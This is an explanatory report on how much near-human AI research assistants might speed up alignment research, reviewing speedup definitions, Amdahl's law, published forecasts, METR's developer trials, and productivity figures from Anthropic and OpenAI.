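# How much near-human AI research assistants could speed up alignment research

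## What would it mean for AI to speed up alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, whatever their goals. The two fields share most of their tools. AI systems now do some of the work in both, and several plans for the arrival of very advanced AI rely on them to do most of the alignment work. People disagree about how much this would speed up alignment research, partly because the evidence is limited and partly because those who quote a speedup often don't say what has sped up.

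Much of an alignment researcher's daily work is the same as any machine-learning researcher's. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the everyday empirical work as writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations (tests of how a model behaves, for instance whether it lies) and red-teaming (attacking a model to provoke bad behaviour). Researchers also have to interpret the results, which is hard when the experiment used a small, harmless model and the worry is about a large, dangerous one. Some of the work needs hardly any computing, such as choosing which question to pursue, defining concepts like "deception" precisely enough to test for them, and building theories of why training produces one goal and not another.

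### Where the idea came from

The plan to hand alignment research to AI, in its current form, dates from March 2022, when Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed an "alignment MVP" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In start-ups, an MVP, or "minimal viable product", is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. Leike reasoned that solving the whole problem might be too hard for unaided humans, but that building a useful assistant would be much easier, because it need not be smarter than the best human experts and can work without access to the open internet. People can also check its proposals, which Leike found easier than coming up with good ones. He also thought that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them,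 so AI labour would let organisations turn money and computing power into progress. He acknowledged one drawback, which is that such a system could probably speed up capabilities research too.

OpenAI made this idea a company goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike, promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date, and set a goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team would first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he expected the first such system to work out how to align the next version of itself, rather than start on superintelligence right away. That version would take on a wider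 range of problems, and so on.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set the bar higher, describing an "alignment MVP" that performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He also argued for building one first. If humans can build an aligned superintelligence directly, they can also build an alignment MVP, because it is no harder to align, and then do the rest with its help. Aiming for an alignment MVP first therefore rules nothing out, and it may make success possible where humans alone would fail. But the argument does little to show whether this can be done in the time available. Carlsmith lists running out of time, even with an alignment MVP, among the failures for which he has no clever answer.

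Bowkis and colleagues (2026) called automating alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, but argued that people are much worse at checking such research than the plan requires. Meanwhile, companies have widened their targets to AI research as a whole. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was aiming to have an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions by March 2028. Some people hope such systems will produce a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts fear them.

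### What "near-human" means

A near-human AI research assistant is an AI system that does much of a human researcher's work at roughly human quality, with or without supervision. Real systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they don't approach human ability along a single scale. Leike told Filan in 2023 that language models were already far better than people at translation and at knowing facts, and worse at arithmetic. He therefore expected developers to automate one type of task after another across everyone's job, rather than replace employees one by one. His examples are dated, but AI abilities are still uneven. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) builds a scenario around an extreme case, a "superhuman coder" that finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as a company's best programmer while humans still choose most of the experiments.

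Task length matters as well as task type. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described a research engineering benchmark on which AI agents beat humans at two-hour tasks but succeeded less often than humans at eight-hour ones. As models improve, that crossover moves towards longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) warned in January that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean people can delegate any job shorter than a working day. Some tasks are worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure does serious damage or is hard to notice. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs half as many interventions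 will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

### Three things "10x" can refer to

The narrowest meaning of a speedup is **time saved on one task**, as when a job that took ten hours now takes one. METR (2026) estimated in February, from transcripts of seven technical staff, that a coding agent had sped up their work by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13 on the tasks for which they used it. METR treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people tend to give the agent tasks it does well and tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand.

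The **labour multiplier** is a broader measure. It is how many times more research labour is available with AI than without it, counting meetings, reading and thinking as well as code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, makes this precise with a hypothetical choice. A company can either keep its AI tools or give them up and have every employee do everything X times as fast. The multiplier is the X at which the company would be indifferent between the two. Greenblatt wrote the essay because Anthropic had published a figure of about 4x for the productivity gain from one of its models, and outsiders could not tell whether it meant this multiplier or something much weaker, such as how much slower staff would be if they did their current tasks by hand.

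His test concerns serial speed, which is how fast one worker completes steps that must follow one another. A company could also get more labour in parallel, by having X times as many workers of the same skill. Greenblatt considers a parallel gain much less useful than a serial gain of the same size. One reason is that nobody can interpret a result before the experiment has run, or sensibly choose the next experiment before interpreting the last. Ten people can try ten ideas at once, but they cannot complete ten dependent steps in the time of one. They also have to keep each other informed, and *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, cites Fred Brooks's rule from software engineering that this overhead grows with the square of the team's size. AI can supply both kinds of labour, because a developer can run more copies by buying more chips, and each copy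 may also work faster than a person. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder comes in thirty times as many copies as the company has researchers, each at thirty times human speed, but multiplying the two to get 900 times the useful labour would overstate the gain.

The **progress multiplier**, or speedup in the strict sense, is how many times faster the field's results arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it for AI research as the number N such that N weeks without AI help bring as much progress as one week with it. People probably imagine this when they hear that "AI will make alignment research ten times faster". It is usually the smallest of the three numbers, since research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. As a rough rule for AI research in general, Redwood Research estimates the progress multiplier by raising the serial labour speedup to the power 0.55. Labour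 that is 4 times faster then makes progress about 2.1 times faster, and labour that is 10 times faster makes it about 3.5 times faster. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent and finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give a multiplier of 2 to 5 in the tenfold case. For alignment projects that need few experiments, the multiplier would be closer to the labour speedup.

### When tasks gain unequally

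Because near-human assistants are uneven, most of the distance between a saving on one task and a gain in labour comes from the tasks that AI helps with least. The standard tool here is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described the limits of parallel computers; *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) carries it over to people working with AI. Let task $i$ take a share $f_i$ of a researcher's time, and let AI make that task $s_i$ times faster. The overall speedup is

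$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / s_i}.$$

Each term in the sum is the time that a task still takes, as a fraction of the original week. Suppose that half the work becomes 10 times faster and the other half does not change. The fast half now takes 0.05 of the week instead of 0.5, the slow half still takes 0.5, and the overall speedup is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Even if the fast half took no time, the speedup would be 2. The maximum speedup is lower when a smaller share of the work is accelerated. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which a stage that takes a fifth of the time becomes 20 times faster, for an overall speedup of 1.235.

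The same arithmetic explains why Leike told Filan that he would want AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people still do a tenth of the original work, the gain is at most 10x, and if they do a hundredth, it is at most 100x. These limits assume that using AI adds no human work, but someone has to write the instructions and check the output. A claim that AI does 90% of the work is therefore much weaker than a claim of a 10x labour multiplier.

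Amdahl's law has a weakness in the other direction. It assumes that researchers go on doing the same mix of work, when in fact they respond to cheap code by writing more of it, running a quick experiment where they would once have argued about what it was likely to show. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that others there disagree with him, allows for this with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

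$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Here $U$ is the gain in a researcher's output, $\beta$ the share of time spent coding before AI, $g$ the speedup on coding, and $\sigma$ a measure of how well extra code can substitute for other work. At $\sigma = 0$ it cannot substitute at all, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At $\sigma = 1$ the formula becomes $g^\beta$, so the gain in the half-and-half example is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, instead of 1.8. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for alignment research. Kwa infers from the growth in Anthropic's code output that $\sigma$ is probably at least 0.5 there, though the inference relies on counting lines of code.

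The example also shows how one person can honestly report very different figures. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of it coding, and $\sigma$ is 1, so she keeps dividing her hours evenly. Asked only about her coding, she would report a 10x gain. Last year's week of work would now take her 22 hours, a 1.8x gain. This year's week includes code that would have taken 200 hours by hand, plus 20 hours of other work, so it would take 220 hours without AI, a 5.5x gain. The value of her research has risen 3.2x. In May, METR (2026) set out the general pattern that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain on old tasks is never larger than the gain in value, which is never larger than the gain on new tasks.

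How much AI speeds up a task depends a good deal on whether people can tell a good result from a bad one. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a research paper implies, have no such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the answers. Some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few people could write down a rule for it. The troublesome ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, because people cannot reliably train an AI on their own judgements or trust themselves to catch its errors. Alignment research contains both crisp and fuzzy tasks, and its total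 speedup depends heavily on the proportions.

### Holding capabilities still

A capability hold is a deliberate period in which developers stop building more capable AI but keep using what they have. It is one form of what Carlsmith calls capability restraint, which also covers milder slowdowns. During a hold, alignment researchers keep working with existing AI assistants, so the progress they make equals the length of the hold times the progress multiplier. A one-year hold yields a year's worth of unassisted progress if AI adds nothing, and five years' worth if it makes the field five times faster. A developer that holds alone can do so only for about as long as its lead, the time rivals need to catch up, but a large multiplier could make even a few months worthwhile. Carlsmith doubts that the world will manage a long global pause, and thinks that if only a little restraint is possible,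 the overall prospects depend centrally on whether people can automate alignment research safely.

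## How large do published estimates say the speedup could be?

Few people have estimated how much AI could speed up alignment research, and most of those who have were counting labour or giving a personal judgement. The more detailed estimates concern AI research in general, and people who write about alignment borrow them for lack of better ones. The estimated multipliers run from about 2 to 52,000. Most of that range comes from differences in what people multiplied and in how capable an AI they imagined.

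### Estimates for alignment research

The largest figure comes from a goal that Leike described to Filan in 2023. He wanted automated alignment researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", because he thought humans had no other way to keep up if AI progress became very fast. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum post, calculates how much automation this would take. Doing a thousand years of work in a week is a 52,000-fold speedup, and by Amdahl's law, AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work to achieve it.

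This reading makes the goal harder than it needs to be, because a thousand years of work for one researcher is one year of work for a field of a thousand people. If a field of that size did 1,000 researcher-years of work every week, its labour would have grown 52-fold, and people could still do about 2% of the original work themselves. Either way, Leike's figure is a target and is weak evidence of what AI is likely to achieve.

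Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a much more explicit calculation in 2023. He imagined a cautious group of AI developers with a lead of some months over its rivals. The group advances until a more capable model would pose a significant risk of taking over. It then stops all capabilities research and uses its computing power to run copies of its existing AI as alignment researchers. Finnveden calculated how much labour each month of lead would provide.

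Finnveden started with the supply of tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models read and write. Training a large model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer that has just finished training can run many copies on the same chips. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, the post Finnveden took his inputs from, gives at least 20 million tokens a second for a model trained on a large fraction of the world's AI chips. Finnveden assumed a quarter of the chips that existed in early 2023, running for a year.

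A rough check gives the same figure. Such a model would have about 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. The "Chinchilla" rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 220 trillion tokens. Training on that much text in a year means processing 7 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the same chips could generate about 21 million a second.

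Finnveden then assumed that 100 tokens would produce as much alignment progress, on average, as one second of a human researcher's time, so an eight-hour day of human work equals 2.9 million tokens. He also assumed that the 100 tokens would come from ten parallel streams, each producing ten tokens, and that each stream would run at 50 tokens a second. One AI "researcher" is therefore a group of ten streams that would produce 500 tokens a second and do five seconds of human work every second. Because it would run 24 hours a day while a person works eight, it would do 15 months of a person's work in one month.

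Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would buy the equivalent of 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. But his inputs actually give about 46,000. His footnote uses a slightly more exact supply of 23 million tokens a second. Dividing by 100 gives 230,000 seconds of research every second, and dividing that by 15 gives his 15,000. The trouble is that the 15 already includes the 24-hour day and the 230,000 does not. With the longer day on both sides, the number of researchers is

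$$\frac{230{,}000 \times 3}{15} = 46{,}000,$$

which is also what you get by dividing 23 million tokens by the 500 that each AI researcher uses. The units in the footnote slip as well. It gives a total of $6\times10^{11}$ "tokens per second", but that number is the researcher-seconds in a month. Converting it into eight-hour days gives the same 46,000. With the corrected figure, a month of lead buys about 57,500 years of research labour, compared with 18,750 in the original.

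A factor of three matters much less, though, than the exchange rate of 100 tokens per second of research. Finnveden wrote that he had more or less made up that number, and he asked for better analysis. If a second of research takes 1,000 tokens, a month of lead yields a tenth as much labour. The split into ten streams is also a guess, and it determines how fast each researcher works. If the 100 tokens had to be generated one after another, the same chips would run 460,000 researchers, each doing only 1.5 months of work per month. The total labour would be the same, but much more of it would be parallel, and so probably less useful.

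Finnveden estimated that a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing, over four months instead of twelve, would provide 100 times as many researchers, or 1.5 million on his original count. Under the Chinchilla rule, extra computing goes equally into a bigger model and more training text, so 1,000 times the computing lets the developer process about 32 times as many tokens. Finishing in a third of the time takes three times as many chips, which raises the multiple to about 100.

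Finnveden did not turn any of this labour into a progress multiplier, and he listed several reasons it might help less than it seems to. If the methods that keep the AI aligned depend on human supervision, the number and speed of the supervisors could limit everything else. AI systems will also have a different mix of talents from people, so a single exchange rate between tokens and researchers is unrealistic. A developer would also have to be confident that the AI was safe to use this way, which is a higher bar than the AI simply being safe.

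His calculation counts workers, but some parts of alignment research, usually theory, are said to gain little from more workers. In a 2023 online discussion of AI companies' safety policies, one participant estimated that AI of roughly human level could speed up theory 5 to 10 times. The participant's reasoning was that theoretical work is hard to divide among people, so the serial speed of AI would help. They were not confident of a speedup above 30 times, but did not think it impossible. Their example was the theory team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They said the team's work produces many fairly straightforward mathematical problems, and that solving these quickly would speed up the whole programme.

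Another participant doubted that theorists spend most of their time on well-defined problems, since it would then be odd that theory groups hadn't hired many more mathematicians. This critic also thought that even if AI made a month of progress in a day, people could not absorb it that quickly, and expected the most important research directions to gain least. Still, the critic agreed that a speedup of 5 to 10 times was not implausible. Both participants were giving judgements, but their disagreement is easier to test now, because the more optimistic one blamed the uselessness of AI for theory partly on how bad it was at mathematics, and AI is no longer bad at mathematics.

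In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher gives a similar estimate for empirical work, a speedup of 3 to 5 times with AI that is still safe to use. Most of the gain comes from speeding up one slow loop of running an experiment with many different settings, analysing the results and running it again with new settings. The results are usually clear numbers that take little thought to interpret. The researcher expected designing good changes to the training process to be too hard for the models of the time. Reaching 10 times would take models that can repeat this loop more times without help and offer better ideas. The researcher didn't know how capable those models would have to be, but guessed that they weren't far off. The estimate is one person's judgement about a kind of work that suits AI well.

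### Estimates borrowed from AI research in general

The most detailed estimate of how much full automation would speed up research comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) considered what would happen once AI could do all the research at an AI company. They assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed, so that research labour would grow 900-fold while computing power stayed fixed. They estimated that AI software would at first improve 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. "Software" here means algorithms, data and everything else that improves AI apart from more computing power.

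They compared several methods:

- **Asking researchers for the total.** In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five AI researchers considered how quickly several years of normal progress would go by if they had such AI. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so they doubled this to 10 for software alone.
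- **Asking researchers about each source of gain.** When the same people estimated separately the gains from fewer bugs, smaller experiments and so on, the result was 14 times, or 28 for software.
- **Asking how much a shortage of computing power would hurt.** Researchers whom the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario interviewed thought that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. With some further assumptions, this gives 21 times.
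- **Applying a simple economic model.** The 30-fold gain in thinking speed multiplies progress by $30^{0.5}$, or about 5.5. The 30-fold gain in numbers multiplies it by only $30^{0.3}$, or about 2.8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Together they give about 15 times.

They also cited Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimated speedups of 5 times for a superhuman coder, which is perhaps a little less capable than the AI they had in mind, and 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher, which is much more capable. Their own median of 8 times is lower than most of these figures. They leaned low because weaker AI will probably have found the easy improvements before full automation arrives. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

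The interviews had only five participants, who were imagining something none of them had seen, and the economic model depends on exponents its two authors chose. So the agreement between methods is some evidence, but weaker evidence than four independent measurements would provide.

The paper's most quoted results include a feedback loop that follows the initial jump: better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that this loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. During a capability hold, nobody is building better AI, so the loop stops and only the initial jump remains. Their scenario also has no pauses for people to understand what the AI has found or to check that it is safe, and an alignment project would need many of them.

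Davidson's *Speed-up calculator*, also from Forethought, covers the case in which the feedback loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating. It assumes that computing power keeps growing after automation, so a company can run more and better AI researchers every year. Their number and quality grow faster than its human staff does today. The loop multiplies the pace by a further $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ measures how strongly better AI feeds back into research. At $r = 0.5$ the loop doubles the pace, and as $r$ approaches 1 the pace grows without limit. Davidson's quick guesses for the inputs gave 3.3 times faster software progress. If software accounts for half of all progress, total AI progress becomes about 2.1 times faster.

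This number is smaller than 8 because the calculator deals with how fast the research workforce grows after automation, while the 8 comes mostly from the sudden 900-fold jump in labour.

The most recent estimates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which updated its forecasts in August 2026. It now relies most on "coding uplift", the speedup that AI gives to software engineers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that coding uplift is 2x today and that the amount above 1x doubles every five months. For the point when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, his median estimate is about 20x, and the project's full model gives 32x.

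Going from 2 to 20 takes a little over four doublings, so the simple version of the forecast reaches full coding automation in about 21 months, by the spring of 2028. Kokotajlo based his starting point on staff surveys at Anthropic, a METR study, and a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplies all AI research labour by 1.7. Members of the project have also said that an earlier uplift figure was equivalent to extra engineers working in parallel, and that its square root was the gain in serial speed. On that definition, an uplift of 2 means a serial speedup of only about 1.4.

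The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by about three to five years, largely because the project had become less optimistic about AI speeding up research before that point. The project's August update found that real progress was roughly 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

Panels of forecasters have been more cautious. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on other questions, how likely AI progress was to become at least three times faster. The median estimate was 20% in the first group and 8% among the superforecasters.

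The question was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a newer model using older algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, effective compute has grown fourfold. Because the measure includes physical chips as well as software, AI could greatly speed up research without producing this threefold acceleration. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up.

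The two groups gave closer answers when METR asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Supposing that AI had succeeded on day-long tasks hardly changed their views, because many of them already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful.

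METR called these results suggestive because the sample was small and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Some participants also seem to have interpreted "threefold acceleration" differently.

Forecasts from such panels may be too low. In a later survey of a different panel, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though this took only five correct answers out of 15. Forecasters can also underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about the speed of research, because it is unclear how much a gain in those scores would speed it up.

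### Comparing the figures

| Estimate | Figure | Quantity | AI assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, as tested in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* | Thousands of years of work a week | Alignment labour | Fully automated alignment researchers | Goal |
| Finnveden, 2023 | 15,000 researchers for 15 months per month of lead (46,000 when corrected) | Alignment labour | Does a second of research with 100 tokens | Arithmetic on a guess |
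| Participant in a 2023 online discussion | 5 to 10 times, perhaps above 30 | Progress in alignment theory | Roughly human level, under control | Judgement |
| *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* | 3 to 5 times | Safety research | Still safe to use | One researcher's judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | AI software progress | 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed | Interviews, a simple model and judgement |
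| Davidson | 3.3 times (2.1 for all AI progress) | AI software progress | Full automation, with computing power still growing | Formula with guessed inputs |
| AI Futures Project | 2 times now, about 20 at full automation | Coding labour | Current models, then fully automated coding | Surveys, a study and judgement |
| METR | 20% or 8% chance of 3 times before 2029 | Growth in effective compute | None specified | Median forecasts of 18 people |

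Thomas Kwa has also used multipliers of 10, 20 and 40 to work out what a capability hold would buy.

Averaging these figures would mix estimates of labour with estimates of progress. For illustration, if the field had 1,000 alignment researchers, Finnveden's corrected figure would multiply its labour by 690. If alignment research followed Davidson and Houlden's economic model, this would speed up progress about 12 times, compared with about 9 times for his original figure. The threefold error has little effect on the speedup because it changes only the number of researchers working in parallel. Even 12 may be too high, since the model holds computing power for experiments constant, while Finnveden assumes that all computing power goes to running the AI researchers. Nobody has fitted such a model to alignment research.

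The estimates also assume different AI systems, so a figure of 2 for today's coding tools and a figure of 8 for AI that has replaced every researcher can both be right. The estimates are not independent either. Davidson and Houlden used interviews and forecasts from the *AI 2027* team, and Kokotajlo, who belongs to that team, partly deferred to Greenblatt's and Lifland's sense of how quickly uplift is growing. Similar numbers from these groups are therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

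A multiplier for AI research in general can't simply be applied to alignment research, and the two speedups may even move in opposite directions. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) is about a plan to hand safety work over to AI once it is capable enough. If that work needs conceptual research that is hard to check, and AI is comparatively bad at such research, then AI may already be speeding up AI research enormously by the time the handover is possible. A very high multiplier for AI research would then be a sign that alignment research had fallen behind.

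## How much do AI tools speed up researchers now?

The speedup AI gives researchers now has proved hard to measure, even though they already use it every day. Much of the evidence comes from programmers and from staff at AI companies, whose work only partly overlaps with alignment research.

### A safety researcher's revised estimate

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher guessed that their own work could go 3 to 5 times as fast as it had a year earlier if AI companies stopped improving their models and people spent the next 6 to 12 months building better tools around the existing ones. The speedup over the latest month or two was smaller, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times.

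The work was interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) that tries to split a network's parameters into simpler parts. The team was testing more than 20 training formulas and other details on toy models, which are tiny networks built for such tests. Testing every setting at once would have taken a long time and produced more output than a person could digest. The researcher wanted many agents to each run and analyse a few rounds of experiments, while people reviewed a shortlist of results and chose what to investigate next.

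Two months later the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times, for the same line of research and the same 6 to 12 months of better tools. The team had switched from toy models to real ones. Runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, the measures of success were less clear, and the team spent more of its time thinking hard about which variants were worth running.

By Amdahl's law, a change in the share of a team's time that the loop takes can easily halve the overall speedup. For example, if agents made the loop 10 times faster, a team that spent 80% of its time on the loop would work about 3.6 times faster overall, while one that spent 40% would work about 1.6 times faster.

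The researcher still stood by 3 to 5 times for the earlier work, and blamed the mistake on generalising from it. Both figures are guesses about tools that did not exist yet. But the reason for the change probably applies widely, because researchers first try many alignment ideas on toy models and then have to show that they work on real ones. A speedup seen early in a project may therefore be larger than the speedup over the whole project.

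One reader of the post agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on routine chores, but thought the chores were hard to automate. They expected to gain more from better experimental infrastructure than from handing work to agents.

### Trials with programmers

Nobody timed the safety researcher's work, and people can be poor judges of how much AI helps them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran with experienced open-source programmers in the first half of 2025 (summarised in METR 2026). The programmers listed 246 tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the programmers recorded how long it took.

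In one study, programmers who already knew their code well took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools from early 2025 (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). The slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools, but the gap between felt and measured speed is still relevant, because most of the large speedups that people report today are also self-estimates.

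METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning programmers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made programmers even less willing to take part or submit such tasks. Programmers who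 ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

So the trial was probably missing the people and tasks that gain most, and METR thinks its estimates are likely to be a lower bound. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns against online posts that turned the result into an "18% productivity boost". A reanalysis of the data gives some idea of the direction of the bias. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted, before random assignment, would go much faster with AI, and 25% for the programmer who seemed to gain most. Programmers therefore have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up, even if they exaggerate the size of the speedup.

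Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and even the favourable end of the interval, 38% less, is a speedup of only 1.6. AI companies have collected much higher figures from their own staff, though those staff also use newer models. METR is considering trials with fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. The second design would stop people from holding back tasks, but would probably make volunteers even harder to find.

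### What AI companies measure

Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees how much its models help them. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the company's March poll of 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about its definition.

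Reported gains have grown quickly. An earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, gave a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. By October 2026, staff with access to the most capable internal model put their average gain at about 12x, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

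These numbers don't form a proper trend because the groups and questions differed. The October figure came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in an Anthropic risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

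In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its main codebase), up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

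Some of the extra code also does work that previously took too much effort to be worth doing. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. As with other new tasks, the time saved probably overstates the gain in value.

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, a measure that covers research as well as code (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The share of work Claude leads doesn't directly measure the speedup. If those tasks would otherwise have taken 26% of the staff's time and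 now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could improve a researcher's decisions. It took 129 moments from working sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whose choice was better. Mythos Preview's choice was judged better 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' choices were judged better only about 20% of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which kind of moment they are in, so a model's second opinion is useful only if they can tell good advice from bad.

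In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

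These numbers measure use, and an agent that runs for eight hours may do a week's work or make little progress, so 3.1 agent-workdays can't be read as a labour multiplier of 3 or 4. OpenAI has some evidence of results. Success rates on researchers' tasks, as graded by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown a lot. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what researchers asked agents to do.

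One clearer sign of saved time came from technical support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions.

### How gains shrink on the way to results

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in software, where AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

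Amdahl's law can account for most of this difference. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole process becomes 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The match may be partly coincidence, since 180% is the top of a range and a count of releases doesn't measure their quality.

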